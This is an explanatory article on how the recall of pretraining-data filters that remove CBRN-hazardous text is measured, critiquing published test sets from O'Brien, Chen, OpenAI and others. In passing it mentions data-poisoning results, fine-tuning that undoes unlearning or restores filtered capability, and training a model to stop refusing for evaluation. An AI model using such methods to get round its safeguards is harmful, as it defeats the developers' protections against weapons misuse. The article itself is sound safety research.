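# Expert-labeled test sets for measuring filters that remove hazardous documents from AI training data

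## Why a filter's recall depends on labeled documents

A language model gets most of its knowledge from its pretraining data, the very large body of text on which a developer first trains it. Most of that text usually comes from the web, and nobody reads it all beforehand. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained a fairly small model on 409,935,485 documents. Pretraining data also contains a little text that could help a person make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, and a model trained on all the data may learn from that text too.

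Developers can train a finished model to refuse requests for hazardous knowledge, screen its answers, or try "unlearning", a further round of training meant to suppress one subject. All of these methods act after the model has learned the material. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude from how these methods have performed that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it. Users word their requests to get past refusals, and anyone who has the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can reverse unlearning with a little fine-tuning, which is additional training on a smaller body of text. A filter, meaning the whole procedure that decides which documents to remove from the pretraining data, acts before the model learns the material.

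*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) calls filtering one of the most common safeguards for models whose weights anyone can download. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with and without chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) text, and tested both on multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics. In their paper, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, the unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. Filtering therefore removed about a third of the model's small lead over chance, with no significant loss on tests of harmless knowledge. In a developer's report, "filtering" can mean much less than this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the word for removing duplicates,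 personal data and sexual material, and mentions detection tailored to individual harms only as a plan.

### From keywords to a score

Having a strong model read every document costs too much. Chen and colleagues built classifiers, which are models that score how hazardous each document is, but their most accurate one was too expensive to run over a whole corpus, so they used a much smaller one. Filtering in two stages can also save money.

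The filter begins with a keyword search. Documents containing too few terms from a list stay in the pretraining data without further inspection. This search takes very little compute but is rather crude, since "virus" also appears in advice on computer security. Documents with enough listed terms go to a classifier, which gives each a score, say between 0 and 1. The filter removes every document that scores above a threshold set by the developer. The filter of O'Brien and colleagues broadly follows this design.

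A hypothetical filter uses a classifier threshold of 0.5. A pancake recipe stays in the training data because it contains no listed term. A local news story about the flu season contains three listed terms, so it goes to the classifier, but it also stays because it scores only 0.04. The filter would have removed the flu story if the developer had set the threshold at 0.03.

The filter removes a hazardous document from the pretraining data only if both stages catch it. Suppose the keyword search passes on 95% of the hazardous documents and the classifier gives 95% of those a score above the threshold. The filter then removes 0.95 × 0.95 of the hazardous documents, or just over 90%. A developer who tests the classifier only on documents that the keyword search has already selected will report 95%, because the test leaves out every hazardous document that uses none of the listed keywords.

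### Counting a filter's errors

Take an invented corpus of 400 million documents, 40,000 of them hazardous. A filter removes 4 million documents, and 36,000 of those are hazardous.

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 36,000 (true positives, TP) | 4,000 (false negatives, FN) | 40,000 |
| Harmless | 3,964,000 (false positives, FP) | 395,996,000 (true negatives, TN) | 399,960,000 |
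| Total | 4,000,000 | 396,000,000 | 400,000,000 |

A "positive" is a document that the filter removes, whether rightly or wrongly. The false negatives, hazardous documents that the filter keeps, also go by the plainer name of misses. Three ratios follow from the table:

- Prevalence, the share of all documents that are hazardous: (TP + FN) / all documents = 40,000 / 400,000,000 = 0.01%
- Recall, the share of all hazardous documents that the filter removes: TP / (TP + FN) = 36,000 / 40,000 = 90%
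- Precision, the share of removed documents that are hazardous: TP / (TP + FP) = 36,000 / 4,000,000 = 0.9%

Accuracy, the share of documents that the filter treats correctly, is useless here because this filter scores 99.0%, while one that removed nothing would score 99.99%.

A precision of 0.9% looks like a fault in the filter, but it comes mostly from the low prevalence. The filter wrongly removes only about 0.99% of the harmless documents, yet harmless documents outnumber hazardous ones by 9,999 to 1. Write π for prevalence, r for recall and f for the share of harmless documents that the filter removes:

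Precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

With π = 0.0001, r = 0.9 and f = 0.0099, this gives the 0.9% above. If the same filter is run on a test collection in which half the documents are hazardous (π = 0.5), its precision rises to 98.9%. Its recall stays at 90%, because the formula for recall does not involve π. Precision measured on a test collection is therefore a poor guide to precision on the web unless hazardous documents are equally prevalent in both. Recall can carry over if the hazardous documents in the collection resemble those on the web.

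Precision and recall both depend on the threshold. If the developer lowers it, the filter removes everything it removed before and more, so recall rises or stays the same, while precision usually falls. A filter that removes every document has a recall of 100%, so a recall figure means little without the threshold, or at least the amount of text removed. One convention, which *SIRF* (2026) uses for a model in industrial content risk control, is to fix the precision that the operator requires, find the lowest threshold that achieves it, and report the recall at that threshold. A developer worried about weapons would do better to fix the recall and accept the resulting precision.

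### Why a miss costs more than a wrong removal

If the developer of the filtered model claims that it lacks a dangerous capability because it never saw the relevant text, the 3,964,000 false positives have no bearing on whether the claim is true. They make the model somewhat less useful, but the developer can partly make up for this by drawing on a larger pool of documents, as Chen and colleagues did so that their filtered and unfiltered models trained on equal numbers. In their experiments, an over-aggressive filter mainly hurt chemistry and biology, the harmless subjects nearest to the hazardous ones, while Rathi and Radford found that their most aggressive filters lowered performance across the board. A developer can measure this loss with ordinary tests of harmless knowledge and raise the threshold if the loss is too large.

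The 4,000 documents the filter missed are different, because the model has trained on them. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues say they "erred on the side of over-filtering".

It is an open question how much a model would learn from 4,000 missed documents among 396 million. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on simple stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as a harmless stand-in for the knowledge to remove, and left in a chosen share of the Spanish stories. The benefit of filtering shrank quickly when even a few remained. This setting exaggerates the problem, because Spanish made up more than half of the text and 1% of the Spanish still came to about 7 million tokens (words and word fragments). The missed documents in the invented corpus are much more thinly spread.

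Shilov and colleagues expect the problem to grow with model size. They cite experiments on data poisoning (planting malicious text in training data) in which the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If accidental misses behave like planted documents, a larger model needs a more accurate filter.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better as models grew. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous material and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters (weights). At the largest size, a model trained after whole documents had been filtered out did about as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. Their classifier was imperfect, so the result is evidence against the idea that any leak defeats a filter. But when they flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a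 small rise from a low error rate made the filter noticeably less effective. Lowering the threshold, which trades precision for recall, made filtering effective even with weak classifiers if the model was large enough. They also suspect that the trend could reverse, with very capable models learning dangerous skills from the few samples that slip through, and they want tests beyond 7 billion parameters.

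Recall also gives every document equal weight, so a filter that misses four thousand encyclopedia entries has the same 90% recall as one that misses four thousand technical manuals. Rathi and Radford note that some text may strongly improve a capability without looking related to it, and a classifier that scores text by subject could miss such text.

Even perfect recall would support a claim only about the model as released. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the pretraining data of protein sequence models, then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences. This restored the lost performance for about 80 dollars of computing time, even at the largest model size. A developer who claims that a model lacks a capability has to allow for an adversary who has the removed documents and can train the model on them.

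### What a reader can check

Precision is easy to check by having an expert read a random sample of the removed documents. In a sample of 1,000 from the 4 million that the filter removed, about nine will be hazardous. Chen and colleagues similarly read samples of the text that their filter had flagged and found that it matched the CBRN information they were targeting.

Reading the removed documents gives no information about recall. The same filter could remove exactly the same 4 million documents, 36,000 of them hazardous, from a second corpus that has another 36,000 hazardous documents among those kept. Recall there would be 50%. The two corpora differ only in the kept documents, where one in 99,000 is hazardous in the first corpus and one in 11,000 in the second. An expert who reads 1,000 kept documents will probably find no hazardous ones in either corpus (the chance is about 99% in the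 first and 91% in the second). To find one miss in the first corpus, the expert would have to read 99,000 kept documents on average, which would take about four years of full-time work at five minutes each.

Reading through everything is feasible when the target is common. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) tested a classifier that sorts incidents involving language models into categories of security risk. The authors checked 323 classifications by hand as part of measuring precision, and a reviewer judged 1,200 incidents to measure recall. By contrast, a random sample of 1,200 documents from the invented corpus would contain, on average, about 0.1 hazardous documents.

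### The labeled test set as a substitute

Real developers don't know how many hazardous documents their corpus contains, as we do for the invented corpus with its 40,000. They estimate recall on a labeled test set, a collection of documents already marked hazardous or harmless. They keep these documents apart from the ones used to build the filter, because a classifier can do well on text it has trained on and badly on anything new. The people or models that assign the labels are annotators, and the labels that the developer treats as correct when scoring the filter are the ground truth. High-quality labels are expensive, as Shilov and colleagues stress, so a test set is tiny beside the corpus. Suppose it holds 500 hazardous documents and the filter removes 450. The developer reports a recall of 90% and assumes that the filter does equally well on the unknown number of hazardous documents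 in the pretraining data.

That assumption can fail through the definition, the annotators, the sample or the passage of time.

Someone has to decide which documents count as hazardous, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that whether a piece of data is harmful depends on its context. A broader definition can change a filter's measured recall even when the filter stays the same. If experts counted 60,000 documents in the invented corpus as hazardous, of which the filter removes 42,000, recall would fall from 90% to 70%.

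Annotators make mistakes whatever definition they use, and those mistakes affect the filter's score. Rathi and Radford generated their labels automatically and describe them as noisy in systematic ways. The 11% error rate they report for their best classifier is its rate of disagreement with those labels, so some of the errors may be in the labels.

The test documents may also differ from the real ones. Chen and colleagues started without labeled documents, so they had a language model write harmful and harmless ones. When they added the classifier that ranked first on this synthetic set to the real filter as a second step, the trained model's score on hazardous questions rose slightly instead of dropping. They suspect that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones.

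Labels also become outdated. A paper that experts labeled harmless can become hazardous when researchers later find a new use for its result, and new subjects appear that no document in an old test set covers. The filter will still score 90% on that set, even if it misses documents that are now hazardous.

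## How published filters have been scored

In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, published F1 scores for filters aimed at weapons-related text. O'Brien's team took most of its labels from an existing benchmark for language models, and Chen's team had a language model write the test documents. Neither team had experts label a random sample of web documents.

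### The F1 score

F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. It is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A filter with 100% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of only 0.18, although the arithmetic mean of the two is 0.55. F1 also ignores true negatives, so the hundreds of millions of harmless documents that a filter correctly keeps don't inflate it the way they inflate accuracy.

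F1 treats a miss and a wrong removal as equally bad, which suits a weapons filter poorly. A classifier with 99% precision and 90% recall has an F1 of 0.94, and so does one with 90% precision and 99% recall, though the first misses ten times as many hazardous documents. The lowest recall possible for a given F1 is F1 / (2 − F1), which occurs when precision is perfect, so an F1 of 0.96 is compatible with any recall from 92.3% to 100%.

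F1 also depends on prevalence, because precision does. At the same threshold, the invented filter with 90% recall has an F1 of 0.018 on its corpus of 400 million documents and 0.94 on a test collection in which half the documents are hazardous.

### Labels borrowed from a benchmark

O'Brien's team took its ground truth from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li and colleagues released in 2024. WMDP consists of four-way multiple-choice questions written by subject-matter experts. The questions test proxy knowledge, which is close to a hazardous topic but judged safe enough to study openly. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions in six categories, which range from viral vector research to bioterrorism.

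Li and colleagues also released collections of documents to go with the questions. The biology collection has a "forget" set of 24,453 papers containing proxy knowledge, which researchers must apply to download, and a "retain" set of 66,360 papers on general biology. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the papers in both sets come from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. The forget set includes the papers that the question writers drew on. Li and colleagues sampled the retain set from papers outside the forget set and used keywords to exclude papers on the topics of the questions. Producing the WMDP datasets and exams cost the team more than $200,000, which helps explain why other teams reuse them.

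The labels that O'Brien's team calls "expert-labeled" come from experts who wrote exam questions from papers. An expert who writes a question from a paper has judged that it contains something worth asking about. Whether the paper would help someone build a weapon, and whether a developer should remove it from pretraining data, are separate judgments. The forget set has 19 papers for every question, and Li and colleagues don't disclose which question came from which paper, so an outsider can't look up why a particular paper counts as a proxy document.

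Choosing the harmless papers involved even less expert reading. As O'Brien's team describes it, a paper entered the retain set if it was sampled and passed the keyword check. The keyword check probably also makes the test easier, because it can exclude the harmless papers that a filter is most likely to remove by mistake, such as one on flu vaccination in care homes that uses an excluded word.

O'Brien's team saw a different problem. Nearly everything in the collection is a scientific paper, and a classifier trained only on papers might do badly on the lecture transcripts, news articles and exams that also appear on the web. So the team had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, rewrite every proxy paper and a sample of the general biology papers as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article. Because the filter targeted only biology, the team added WMDP's documents on offensive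 cybersecurity, and others on economics, physics, chemistry and law, as harmless examples. The team also had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, label about 75,000 documents from its web corpus.

The team then divided everything into 198,184 documents for training the classifier, 30,337 for tuning, and 30,330 for testing. All versions of a given paper went into the same part, so no test document is a rewrite of a training paper. The test set has this makeup:

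| | Proxy documents | Other documents |
|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 2,444 | 7,483 |
| Rewrites by Llama 3.1 8B | 7,338 | 5,401 |
| Web documents labeled by Llama 3.3 70B | 1,027 | 6,637 |
| Total | 10,809 | 19,521 |

Fewer than a quarter of the proxy documents in the test are papers that Li and colleagues selected, and two thirds are rewrites of those papers by a small model. Each rewrite keeps the label of its original, so an exam made from a paper still counts as a proxy document even if the model left out the relevant passage.

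### What the blocklist's recall covers

The first stage of the filter is a keyword search with a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Llama 3.3 70B extracted scientific terms from the 15,231 forget-set papers in the training part and checked in a second pass that each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. O'Brien's team kept a term only if proxy papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences. The search flags any document that contains two or more of the remaining terms.

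The team scored the blocklist twice, with and without the web documents:

| Test documents | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP documents and rewrites | 58.28% | 98.02% | 0.731 |
| The same, plus web documents labeled by Llama | 44.02% | 98.21% | 0.608 |

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that "the vast majority of proxy documents are likely being filtered". The F1 values are less impressive than the recall. A filter that flagged every document would have an F1 of about 0.60 on the first test and 0.53 on the second. The blocklist's precision of 58.28% on the first test implies that it flagged more than half of the harmless documents.

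The 98% recall is hard to generalize to the web because the blocklist and the test papers come from the same collection. O'Brien's team excluded the test papers when generating the blocklist terms, but Li and colleagues had assembled all of the proxy papers from one database around one set of questions, so terms drawn from 15,000 of them will nearly always match another. The rewrites probably don't change this much, since a lecture based on a paper tends to keep its technical nouns.

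The 98% is a good estimate of how often the blocklist catches other papers of the WMDP kind. But a forum post in everyday language, or a text on a hazardous topic that no WMDP question touches, might contain fewer than two of the terms. Similarly, a list of cricket terms compiled from 15,000 match reports would catch almost every other match report, but it could easily miss a letter describing a game to someone who has never seen one.

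The web documents labeled by Llama come from the text that the filter is meant to screen, but the team drew them from documents that the blocklist had already flagged. Each one contains at least two listed terms, so the blocklist cannot miss any of them.

The published figures bear this out exactly, although O'Brien and colleagues don't discuss it and the inference rests on their counts alone. The first test has 2,444 + 7,338 = 9,782 proxy documents. A recall of 98.02% means that the blocklist caught 9,588 of them, because 9,587 would round to 98.01% and 9,589 to 98.03%. If it also caught all 1,027 proxy documents from the web, its total is

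(9,588 + 1,027) / 10,809 = 10,615 / 10,809 = 98.21%

which is the published figure. A single miss among the web documents would have given 98.20%.

The drop in precision has the same cause. On the first test, the blocklist wrongly flagged about 6,860 harmless documents. Counting all 6,637 harmless web documents as wrongly flagged too lowers the precision to 44.02%, which again matches the published figure. The second row of scores therefore contains no new information about what the blocklist misses.

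Its recall on ordinary web text is unmeasured. Measuring it would require labels for documents the blocklist didn't flag, which made up 91.58% of the pretraining documents, or about 375 million.

The same counts give a rough idea of how much depends on those 375 million. Across the training, tuning and test parts, Llama 3.3 70B judged 8,538 of the 74,865 web documents to be proxy documents, or 11%. If that sample is typical of the 34.5 million documents that the blocklist flagged in the pretraining corpus, the blocklist caught about 3.9 million proxy documents there. Its precision on web text would then be near 11%, far below both published figures, and its recall would depend on how common proxy documents are in the rest:

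| Proxy documents among those not flagged | Number missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 37,500 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 375,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 3.75 million | 51% |

The published test results are compatible with all three rows. Labeling 75,000 of the unflagged documents with the same model would have narrowed the range. If one in 1,000 were proxy documents, the sample would contain about 75 of them, though at so low a rate the model's labeling errors could outnumber them.

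The filter's second stage is a fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large classifier, and the team's description gives its threshold but no precision or recall. The classifier scores long documents in chunks and flags a document if any chunk scores above 0.0105. At that threshold it removed about 5% of the annealing data, a smaller and more scientific body of text used in the last phase of training. At a threshold of 0.5, the figure was 2.02%.

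O'Brien's team trained some models on data filtered by the blocklist alone, and for those models 98% is the recall of the whole filter. For the models whose data also went through the classifier, it is the recall of the first stage only. The recall of the two stages together can only be lower, by an unknown amount.

### Evidence from the trained models

O'Brien's team also tested the trained models on the WMDP-Bio questions, in a form where the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. The unfiltered model answered 36.34% correctly. The model trained on text that had passed the blocklist answered 24.44% correctly, about the 25% expected from guessing. The blocklist must therefore have removed much of the text from which the unfiltered model had learned those answers. Half of the annealing data and all of the earlier pretraining data came from the web, so this result, unlike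 the labeled test, reflects the blocklist's effect on more than scientific papers.

The test is still narrow. The exam questions and the blocklist both derive from WMDP, so the exam covers the topics on which the filter should be strongest. The unfiltered model was also fairly weak, scoring only about 11 points above chance, so small amounts of leftover knowledge would be hard to detect.

A model can also do well on the multiple-choice version of the exam without knowing any biology. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien's team therefore dropped 405 questions that three other language models had answered correctly from the answer choices alone. On the remaining 868, the score fell from 42.97% without filtering to 35.37% with the blocklist, which is still well above chance. Either the filtered model had learned some of the material or it was still guessing from cues in the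 answers, and the score doesn't show which.

The choice of target also limits what the scores can show. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a real deployment needs a carefully drawn line between acceptable and unacceptable behavior, but they used performance on WMDP-Bio instead of trying to draw one.

### Test documents written by a model

Chen and colleagues made the harmful documents in their synthetic test set by asking a "helpful-only" version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which doesn't refuse requests, to answer hazardous questions from WMDP. They made the harmless documents by asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general exam for language models. Each document's label depends on the question used to generate it, so a vague or mistaken answer to a WMDP question still counts as harmful.

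Chen's team used this set to compare several classifiers. The "prompted" classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructed to flag anything that violated a written description of forbidden content, which Anthropic calls a constitution. The "fine-tuned" classifier was a much smaller model trained on labeled harmful and harmless examples. Other methods checked whether a model specialized in harmful text predicted a document better than an ordinary model did, or counted words and word pairs. The team also built a list of hazardous names to search for, but left it out of the comparison because it was meant to catch only some kinds of harm.

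On the synthetic set, the prompted classifier had the highest F1, 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. Their recall was therefore at least 92.3% and 88.7%, respectively. Chen's team didn't publish separate precision and recall figures, the number of documents in the set, or the share that were harmful.

The test set is easier to classify than real pretraining data. Each document is a model's answer to an exam question, and the harmless ones answer ordinary science questions. The set has no obvious source of harmless documents that share much of their vocabulary with hazardous text, such as safety data sheets, histories of arms control and news reports about chemical attacks. It also lacks long documents with a single dangerous paragraph. WMDP's questions cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so radiological and nuclear text apparently went untested, although the filter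 was meant to remove it. The prompted classifier may have had an additional advantage because the model behind it also wrote the test documents.

The ranking did not hold in the real filter. When Chen's team added the prompted classifier after the fine-tuned one, which takes less compute, the trained model's score on hazardous questions rose slightly. One possible reason is the difference between synthetic and real documents. Chen and colleagues also suggest that harm may have a nuanced definition that is hard to put into a prompt but that a fine-tuned model can learn from labeled examples.

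Either explanation would make the F1 ranking unreliable. If the real documents differ from the synthetic ones, the test measured the wrong thing. If the written description missed part of what counts as harmful, the synthetic set was too simple to reveal it, because any sensible description separates answers about weapons from answers about school chemistry. Neither explains why the score rose above that of a model trained on the unfiltered data. The increase is probably noise or an effect of the text that replaced the removed documents.

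When Chen's team used the fine-tuned classifier alone, it lowered the score by about a third of the model's lead over chance. That is a modest loss if the filter really removed nine tenths of the relevant text. The team chose a threshold (0.939) that caused no significant loss on harmless exams, and recall at that threshold may be lower than the F1 implies, which could partly explain why the loss was not larger. A model might also answer some WMDP questions from ordinary biology, which no filter of this kind should remove. Recall may also have been lower on real documents than on synthetic ones. The only real pretraining documents the team reports reading were ones the classifier had flagged, so the published evidence is not enough to tell which of these explanations applies.

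### OpenAI's filter for gpt-oss

OpenAI has disclosed less. It reports in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), for two open-weight models, that it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", using the CBRN filters from its earlier model GPT-4o. It gives no precision, recall or F1 for the filters and doesn't describe any labels.

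OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* briefly describes the original filter. The company combined its Moderation API, a service that flags harmful text, with safety classifiers to catch child sexual abuse material, hateful content, violence and CBRN content. According to the card, filtering can't deal with nuanced harms that depend on context, so most of the effective testing and mitigation happens after pretraining.

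In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing the gpt-oss data. They report that OpenAI also roughly halved several biology-related datasets. OpenAI made no such cut for o4-mini, a model with similar general ability, so the researchers expected it to do better on biology. They trained o4-mini to stop refusing, so that refusals wouldn't distort the comparison, and found that gpt-oss was "actually not off trend". They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

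This result is weak evidence about the CBRN filter. The comparison tested the effect of halving a dataset, which leaves the other half for the model to learn from, and the two models also differ in more than their biology data. Wallace and colleagues could have found the same result whether the CBRN filter's recall was very high or very low.

To support releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as the company could make it. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that this version still fell short of "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI thinks a model could significantly increase the risk of severe harm. This argument did not depend on the filter's accuracy, so an outsider can't infer from it how much hazardous text the filter caught.

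O'Brien and colleagues found that several other developers had publicly mentioned filtering harmful pretraining data, but that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, how they filtered it, or how they evaluated the results.

### Scores from harmless subjects

Several filter scores from 2026 come from experiments on harmless subjects, where researchers can publish more freely. Rathi and Radford, who filter medical text as a stand-in for hazardous text, trained a small classifier on the internal representations of a 224-million-parameter language model, using document labels from Claude Sonnet 4. The classifier's F1 on test documents was 0.941, practically the same as the 0.94 of Anthropic's fine-tuned classifier, but the two scores measure different things. Anthropic's measures how well its classifier tells synthetic answers about weapons from synthetic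 answers about ordinary science, while Rathi and Radford's measures agreement with Claude Sonnet 4 about which documents are medical. If Claude consistently mislabels a type of document, a classifier scores higher by copying the mistake.

*DETER* (2026) shows how much a recall figure depends on the purpose of the filter. Its classifier also picks out medical documents, with an F1 of 0.78 on the test set at the threshold that maximizes F1 on a tuning set. Its AUROC is 0.98, which means that a randomly chosen medical document scores higher than a randomly chosen other document 98% of the time. The AUROC is much higher than the F1, but unlike F1 it does not account for how rare the target is.

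The researchers then used a stricter threshold, with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.51, to choose the documents for their main experiment. They wanted high precision because their method keeps the selected documents and trains the model against them, so every harmless document selected by mistake damages an ability they want to preserve. A recall of 0.51 is acceptable for this purpose but would not be for a weapons filter.

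Simple rules can also supply labels. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) filtered three subjects out of web text. It labeled astronomy by the density of words from a list, the programming language Rust by syntax that only Rust uses, and Chinese by the share of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. The classifier read the first 512 tokens of each document. Adjusting its threshold alone could reduce the labeled tokens left in the data to as little as 1% for Chinese, 3% for Rust and 10% for astronomy.

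The subjects with sharper boundaries were easier to remove. Chinese characters are unmistakable, while astronomy shares many words with other subjects, and hazardous biology is surely closer to astronomy. The 10% figure also depends on the rule that defines astronomy. A page about the night sky that uses too few of the listed words doesn't count as astronomy, so keeping it isn't scored as a miss. The researchers left smaller shares than these only by removing labeled documents directly. A developer can't do that with hazardous text, because nobody has labels for every document in the corpus.

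The same researchers worked out how recall relates to the text that remains when a developer replaces what it removes, as Chen's team did. Their example is a filter that discards chess games containing a check. If a share p of all games contain a check and the filter has recall γ, the share of such games after replacement, as a fraction of the original share, is

f = (1 − γ) / [(1 − p) + p(1 − γ)]

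In the chess data, 94.2% of games contain a check. A filter with 90% recall leaves 66% of the original density of such games, because most of the games that replace the removed ones also contain a check, and the filter misses some of those. This effect nearly disappears with hazardous text. At a prevalence of 0.01%, 90% recall leaves 10% of the original density.

The label sources behind the published scores compare as follows:

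| Label source | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from the WMDP collection, plus rewrites (O'Brien and colleagues) | How often the blocklist catches further papers on the same topics | Web text without the papers' vocabulary, and hazards that WMDP doesn't cover |
| Llama 3.3 70B's labels for flagged web documents (O'Brien and colleagues) | How many flagged web documents contain proxy knowledge, in that model's judgment | All documents that the blocklist didn't flag, and so all its misses |
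| Model-written answers to WMDP and MMLU questions (Chen and colleagues) | Whether a classifier can tell answers to hazardous questions from answers to ordinary science questions | Real pretraining documents and most borderline text |
| Manual review of flagged samples (Chen and colleagues) | Informally, precision on real documents | Misses |
| Claude Sonnet 4's labels (Rathi and Radford) | Agreement with that model about which documents are medical | Mistakes that the classifier and the labeling model share |
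| Word lists, syntax and character counts (*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*) | How much of the text that matches a rule the filter removes | Text on the subject that doesn't match the rule |

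## Deciding what counts as a hazardous document

Most documents in the published test sets took their labels from a collection of papers or an exam question. Ordinary web pages have no such source of labels, so before experts label them, the developer has to write a codebook that defines "hazardous" and gives annotators rules and examples to follow.

The word "hazardous" is too vague on its own. One annotator may picture a well-funded state laboratory using a document and another a lone amateur, and they will label the same document differently without either making a mistake. A codebook breaks the word into narrower questions that annotators can answer by pointing to a line of the text or looking something up, such as "Does the document name a substance on the attached list?" It also needs a rule for combining the answers into a label, worked examples from both sides of the boundary, and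 instructions for doubtful cases.

### Topic, content and uplift

A document can count as hazardous because of its topic (it concerns a listed agent), its content (it gives usable detail) or its uplift (it would help a stated kind of person do a stated harm, beyond what that person could easily find elsewhere). This abstract, about an invented cattle disease, gets different labels under these definitions:

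> We tested cattle on 212 farms for dunmoor fever, a disease on the national list of controlled agents. We found antibodies in 9% of lowland herds and 2% of hill herds. The microbe survived in blood samples for ten days in an ordinary refrigerator, so remote farms can post their samples weekly. We recommend testing bulls before farmers lend them to neighbors.

An annotator who labels by topic marks an abstract as hazardous if the disease it names is on the list. This takes seconds and almost no expertise.

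An annotator who labels by content looks for steps, quantities and conditions. The survival time in a refrigerator is a concrete fact that could help someone keep the microbe alive. A strict annotator would mark the abstract hazardous under this definition too, though a lenient one might not.

To label documents by uplift, an annotator needs a codebook that specifies who might misuse a document, what harm they intend and what help they could get without the document. Suppose the codebook describes a farmhand with no laboratory training who wants to infect a neighbor's herd and can spend a day searching online. The annotator would then label the abstract harmless, because it would not help the farmhand obtain the microbe and any veterinary handbook explains how to store blood.

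| Definition | Label for the abstract | What it wrongly catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Hazardous | Vaccination notices, news reports, histories of outbreaks | Text that doesn't name the agent, agents that nobody has listed, general techniques |
| Content | Probably hazardous | Routine detail from handbooks, safety manuals that describe a danger precisely | A short comment with no steps that points out how two published results fit together |
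| Uplift | Harmless | Text that the annotator wrongly thinks is hard to find | Text that the annotator wrongly thinks is easy to find, and fragments that help only in combination |

Uplift is closest to what a developer wants to prevent, but an annotator can't judge it from the document alone because it depends on what else has been published.

A keyword filter will tend to score well against topic labels, since both depend on the names of agents. Against content labels, the vaccination notices it removes count as false positives, and a detailed text that never names its agent counts as a miss.

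### The official definition of dual-use research of concern

The US government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) is an obvious model for a codebook. It set rules for federally funded biology that could readily be misused to cause serious harm, which the government calls dual-use research of concern (DURC). Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, a preprint from the US research organization RAND, quote the formal definition. It applies to life-science research, and its wording breaks down into four judgments:

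| Wording | What a reader has to judge |
|---|---|
| "based on current understanding, can be reasonably anticipated to provide" | Would a competent scientist today expect this result? |
| "knowledge, information, products or technologies" | Does the work yield something that another person could use? |
| "that could be misapplied to do harm with no, or only minor, modification" | How much further work would a misuser have to do? |
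| "to pose a significant threat with potential consequences to" public health and safety, crops and other plants, animals, the environment, materiel or national security | How large is the possible harm? |

This definition is based mostly on a document's content, with a severity requirement added. It doesn't test whether the information is already easy to find, so it doesn't measure uplift. It also covers only research, which excludes forum posts and textbook chapters. A filter for chemical, radiological and nuclear text needs definitions from elsewhere.

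Few people could apply the four judgments consistently, so the policy used lists to narrow its scope. It defined two categories of research, each with three conditions that all had to be met. Oklahoma State University's *Dual Use Research of Concern* lists the agents in Category 1, and guidance from Texas Tech University numbers that category's experimental outcomes up to nine. Atanda and colleagues give the Category 2 outcomes in full.

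| Condition | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | "Select agents" (microbes and toxins whose possession the government regulates), all pathogens in the highest official risk group, some in the group below, and unclassified ones that call for similar containment | A pathogen likely to spread widely in people and cause moderate to severe disease, or one that the work is expected to turn into such a pathogen |
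| Expected outcome | One of nine, including higher transmissibility, higher virulence and a more susceptible host population | One of four: higher transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion in humans, or work with an extinct or already enhanced pathogen |
| Final judgment | The institution or the funder judges that the research is DURC | The institution or the funder expects an enhanced or extinct pathogen that may threaten public health, health systems or national security |

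Checking the agent condition takes little more than a lookup, and a biologist can usually recognize the outcomes. Only the third condition requires open-ended judgment, and the first two rule out most documents before it applies. A codebook with the same structure would be quick to use, but it would label everything outside the lists harmless.

An older survey gives an idea of how much that could be. For *Results of the Survey*, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, sent questionnaires to members of a large scientific society, and 1,570 life scientists completed them. Among those doing research at the time, 16% considered their work dual use, but only 5% placed it in any of seven categories of worrying experiments, a forerunner of the nine outcomes. Of the scientists whose work was in one of the categories, 30% did not consider it dual use. About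 three quarters of the scientists who considered their work dual use therefore had work outside the categories.

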